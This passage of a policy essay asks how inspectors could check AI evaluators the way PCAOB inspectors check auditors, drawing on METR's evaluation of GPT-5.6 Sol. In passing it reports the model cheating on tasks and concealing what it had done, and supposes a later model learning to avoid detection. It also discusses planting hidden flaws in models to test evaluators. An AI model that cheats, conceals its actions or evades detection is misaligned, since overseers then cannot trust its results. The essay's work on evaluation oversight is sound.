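Records would also be very useful for checking whether a developer's review changed an evaluator's report. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions because of the review, which it understood to be about confidential information. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An inspector could compare the drafts from before and after the review to see what had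 changed.

### How far the comparison with auditors holds

AI evaluators have some of the same reasons as auditors to write defensively. A California auditor could lose its place on the registry over a gap in the file, while careful thought is hard for an inspector to see. If a report states that a model could not carry out a cyberattack, the team may have spent three weeks trying different prompts and tools, or tried one prompt and stopped. "The model failed the task" does not show which happened, just as "4% appears reasonable" in the goodwill file does not show the reasoning behind it.

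Mistakes can also take a long time to surface. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour, which included concealing what it had done. If a later model behaved much better, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator who found nothing wrong with such a model might be right or might have been fooled, and the report could look the same either way.

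Many AI evaluations, though, have a big advantage over audits because someone else can repeat them. Nobody can rerun the packaging business from the date of the audit to see whether 4 percent growth was a reasonable forecast. An inspector can give the same model the same tasks, as long as the developer still provides access to that version. Getting the same access as the evaluator may be harder. METR received a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's raw chain of thought (its written reasoning), neither of which an inspector could simply buy. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators have only the access that ordinary users have.

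Computers can also log each action a model takes during a test, so evaluators need much less time than auditors to record what happened. Such logs are hard to fake convincingly, though Deloitte's staff in Brazil did change a computer's clock. But the logs don't contain the evaluator's reasons. Someone still has to explain why an attempt counted as cheating, and defensive writing would probably appear in that explanation.

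Inspectors of AI evaluations would have far fewer established standards to apply than PCAOB inspectors do. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed research on audits of whole AI systems. It found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities, and over 66 percent of the audits were only concepts or proposals. More than half of the documents did not specify a role for the auditor.

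Vague standards might limit box-ticking at first, because AI evaluators who can't look up an approved method may reason more carefully, like the participants in the experiments that Patil and colleagues reviewed. But evaluators may also protect themselves by recording everything, and an inspector without a clear standard could make arbitrary judgments. A detailed standard could lock in immature practices, a risk that Brundage and colleagues warn about.

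The smallest audit firms said inspection was harder on them, and the same may well be true of small AI evaluators. There are also few evaluators. If only five organisations could test for a particular danger, suspending one would remove a fifth of them, so a regulator might hesitate to punish even a bad one.

AI models change faster than most companies' accounts. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. An inspector who arrived a year later might find that the developer had replaced the model. The inspection could still improve the evaluator's future work, but it would come too late to help anyone who had relied on the report.

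### Why evaluators may need to write more

Too little documentation may currently be a bigger problem for AI evaluation than too much. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, public reports often left out details of their methods, and developers sometimes did not name the evaluators they used. Readers could seldom tell exactly how a test had been run, or whether anyone had softened or withheld a bad result.

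An evaluator may keep excellent records that a contract prevents it from publishing. If its records are as thin as its public reports, however, the first few hours of extra writing would probably be far more useful than the fortieth line of an auditor's checklist, because another evaluator can't repeat a test without knowing the model version, the prompts and the scoring rules.

Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to document their work well enough for another auditor or an oversight body to reproduce it. This suggests that evaluators need to record what someone would need to repeat the test and understand the main decisions, but can leave out much of the rest.

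Writing some things down before a test could improve the test. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators register their questions, measures and success criteria before they see any results. An evaluator who has committed to counting cheating as failure can't later switch to a rule that gives a more convenient answer. Such a commitment is hard to add afterwards for show, provided someone else holds a dated copy.

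But evaluators also need to be able to change their minds. METR already had a standard rule for cheating and still concluded that the result was not robust. If inspectors penalised every departure from the plan, evaluators might follow a plan that no longer made sense.

Audits seem to have improved after inspectors found faults, so the audit evidence doesn't support exempting AI evaluators from inspection for fear of paperwork. It is more useful to ask how to inspect evaluators so that careful testing helps them at least as much as tidy documentation does.

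### Checks that go beyond the file

An inspector could start by rescoring some of the logged attempts. If an evaluator had wrongly scored 20 out of 200 attempts, an inspector who rescored a random 20 of the 200 would have about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one of the errors. Since the logs already exist, this mostly requires time from people who can recognise cheating.

Running the model again would test more of the evaluator's work, including the prompts and the software around the model, but it would cost more and require the developer's cooperation. Inspectors would also have to allow for chance, because if a model solves a task half the time, a second attempt will differ from the first half the time even when nobody has made a mistake.

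An exact rerun also repeats the evaluator's choices. An inspector who followed METR's usual rule would expect to get about 11.3 hours again, and would not learn whether the rule was a good one. Changing the rule and checking whether the conclusion still holds would be more useful. An evaluator who expected inspectors to do this would have a reason to run the same test first.

Tests with known answers come closest to measuring judgment. Inspectors could give evaluators logs in which experts had identified the cheating, or a model that its developer had trained to have a hidden flaw, and count what each evaluator missed. As with the goodwill experiment, they would also need to include cases with nothing wrong, which here means logs of honest attempts and models without hidden flaws.

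Such tests would be expensive to build, and inspectors would have to replace them once the answers leaked. Evaluators who recognised a test would also try harder than usual. Even a fair set of planted flaws gives only a rough result if it is small. An evaluator who caught 8 of 10 flaws might have a true success rate anywhere from 44 to 97 percent. Real flaws may also be stranger than those inspectors think to plant.

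Choosing evaluations at random would make it harder for evaluators to save their best work for the ones they expect inspectors to read, as auditors and students did in the experiments. But inspectors might spend weeks on a minor model and miss a dangerous one. With few evaluations each year, they might also miss the flawed ones by chance. If 2 of an evaluator's 12 evaluations were seriously flawed and inspectors picked 3 at random, they would have a 45 percent chance of picking at least one flawed evaluation. Inspectors could examine every evaluation of the most dangerous models and choose randomly among the rest, but they would need more staff.

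Inspectors could also grade faults by severity, as PCAOB staff have proposed for audits. A missing date would be minor, but it would be serious to omit that treating cheating differently would raise the estimate from 11.3 to more than 270 hours.

Many cases would be harder to grade. Financial auditors have materiality to guide them, but Brundage and colleagues note there is no agreement yet on how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new review. Inspectors could ask whether correcting a fault would change the evaluator's conclusion. In METR's case, the estimate changed by a factor of more than 20, yet METR's view of the "Critical" threshold rested on other evidence. Inspectors could reasonably disagree about how serious an error in the estimate would have been, and evaluators would spend time arguing about grades.

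Unlike the PCAOB, inspectors of AI evaluators could give public credit for sound judgment, for example when an evaluator reports that its result is unreliable. But they would need to look at more than the evaluator's documentation before giving that credit, since two of the bank audits that KPMG reviewed using the stolen list impressed PCAOB inspectors.

Inspectors could instead interview the evaluators, asking why a team counted cheating as failure and what evidence would have changed its decision. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) takes a related approach to AI research by auditing how well the people involved understand the research, which no earlier proposal it reviewed had done. However, interviews favour people who speak well, and a firm can coach its staff for them.

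All of these checks need inspectors who could do the evaluators' job, and few people could. California's registration fees can't exceed the reasonable cost of administering the registry law, so they may not pay for many experts or reruns. Inspectors would probably have to come from the evaluators or the AI companies, and some would want to go back, which is how KPMG hired Sweet. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They accept that a long wait could leave too few experts, and suggest that recent employees of AI companies could take narrow technical roles in an audit without leading it.
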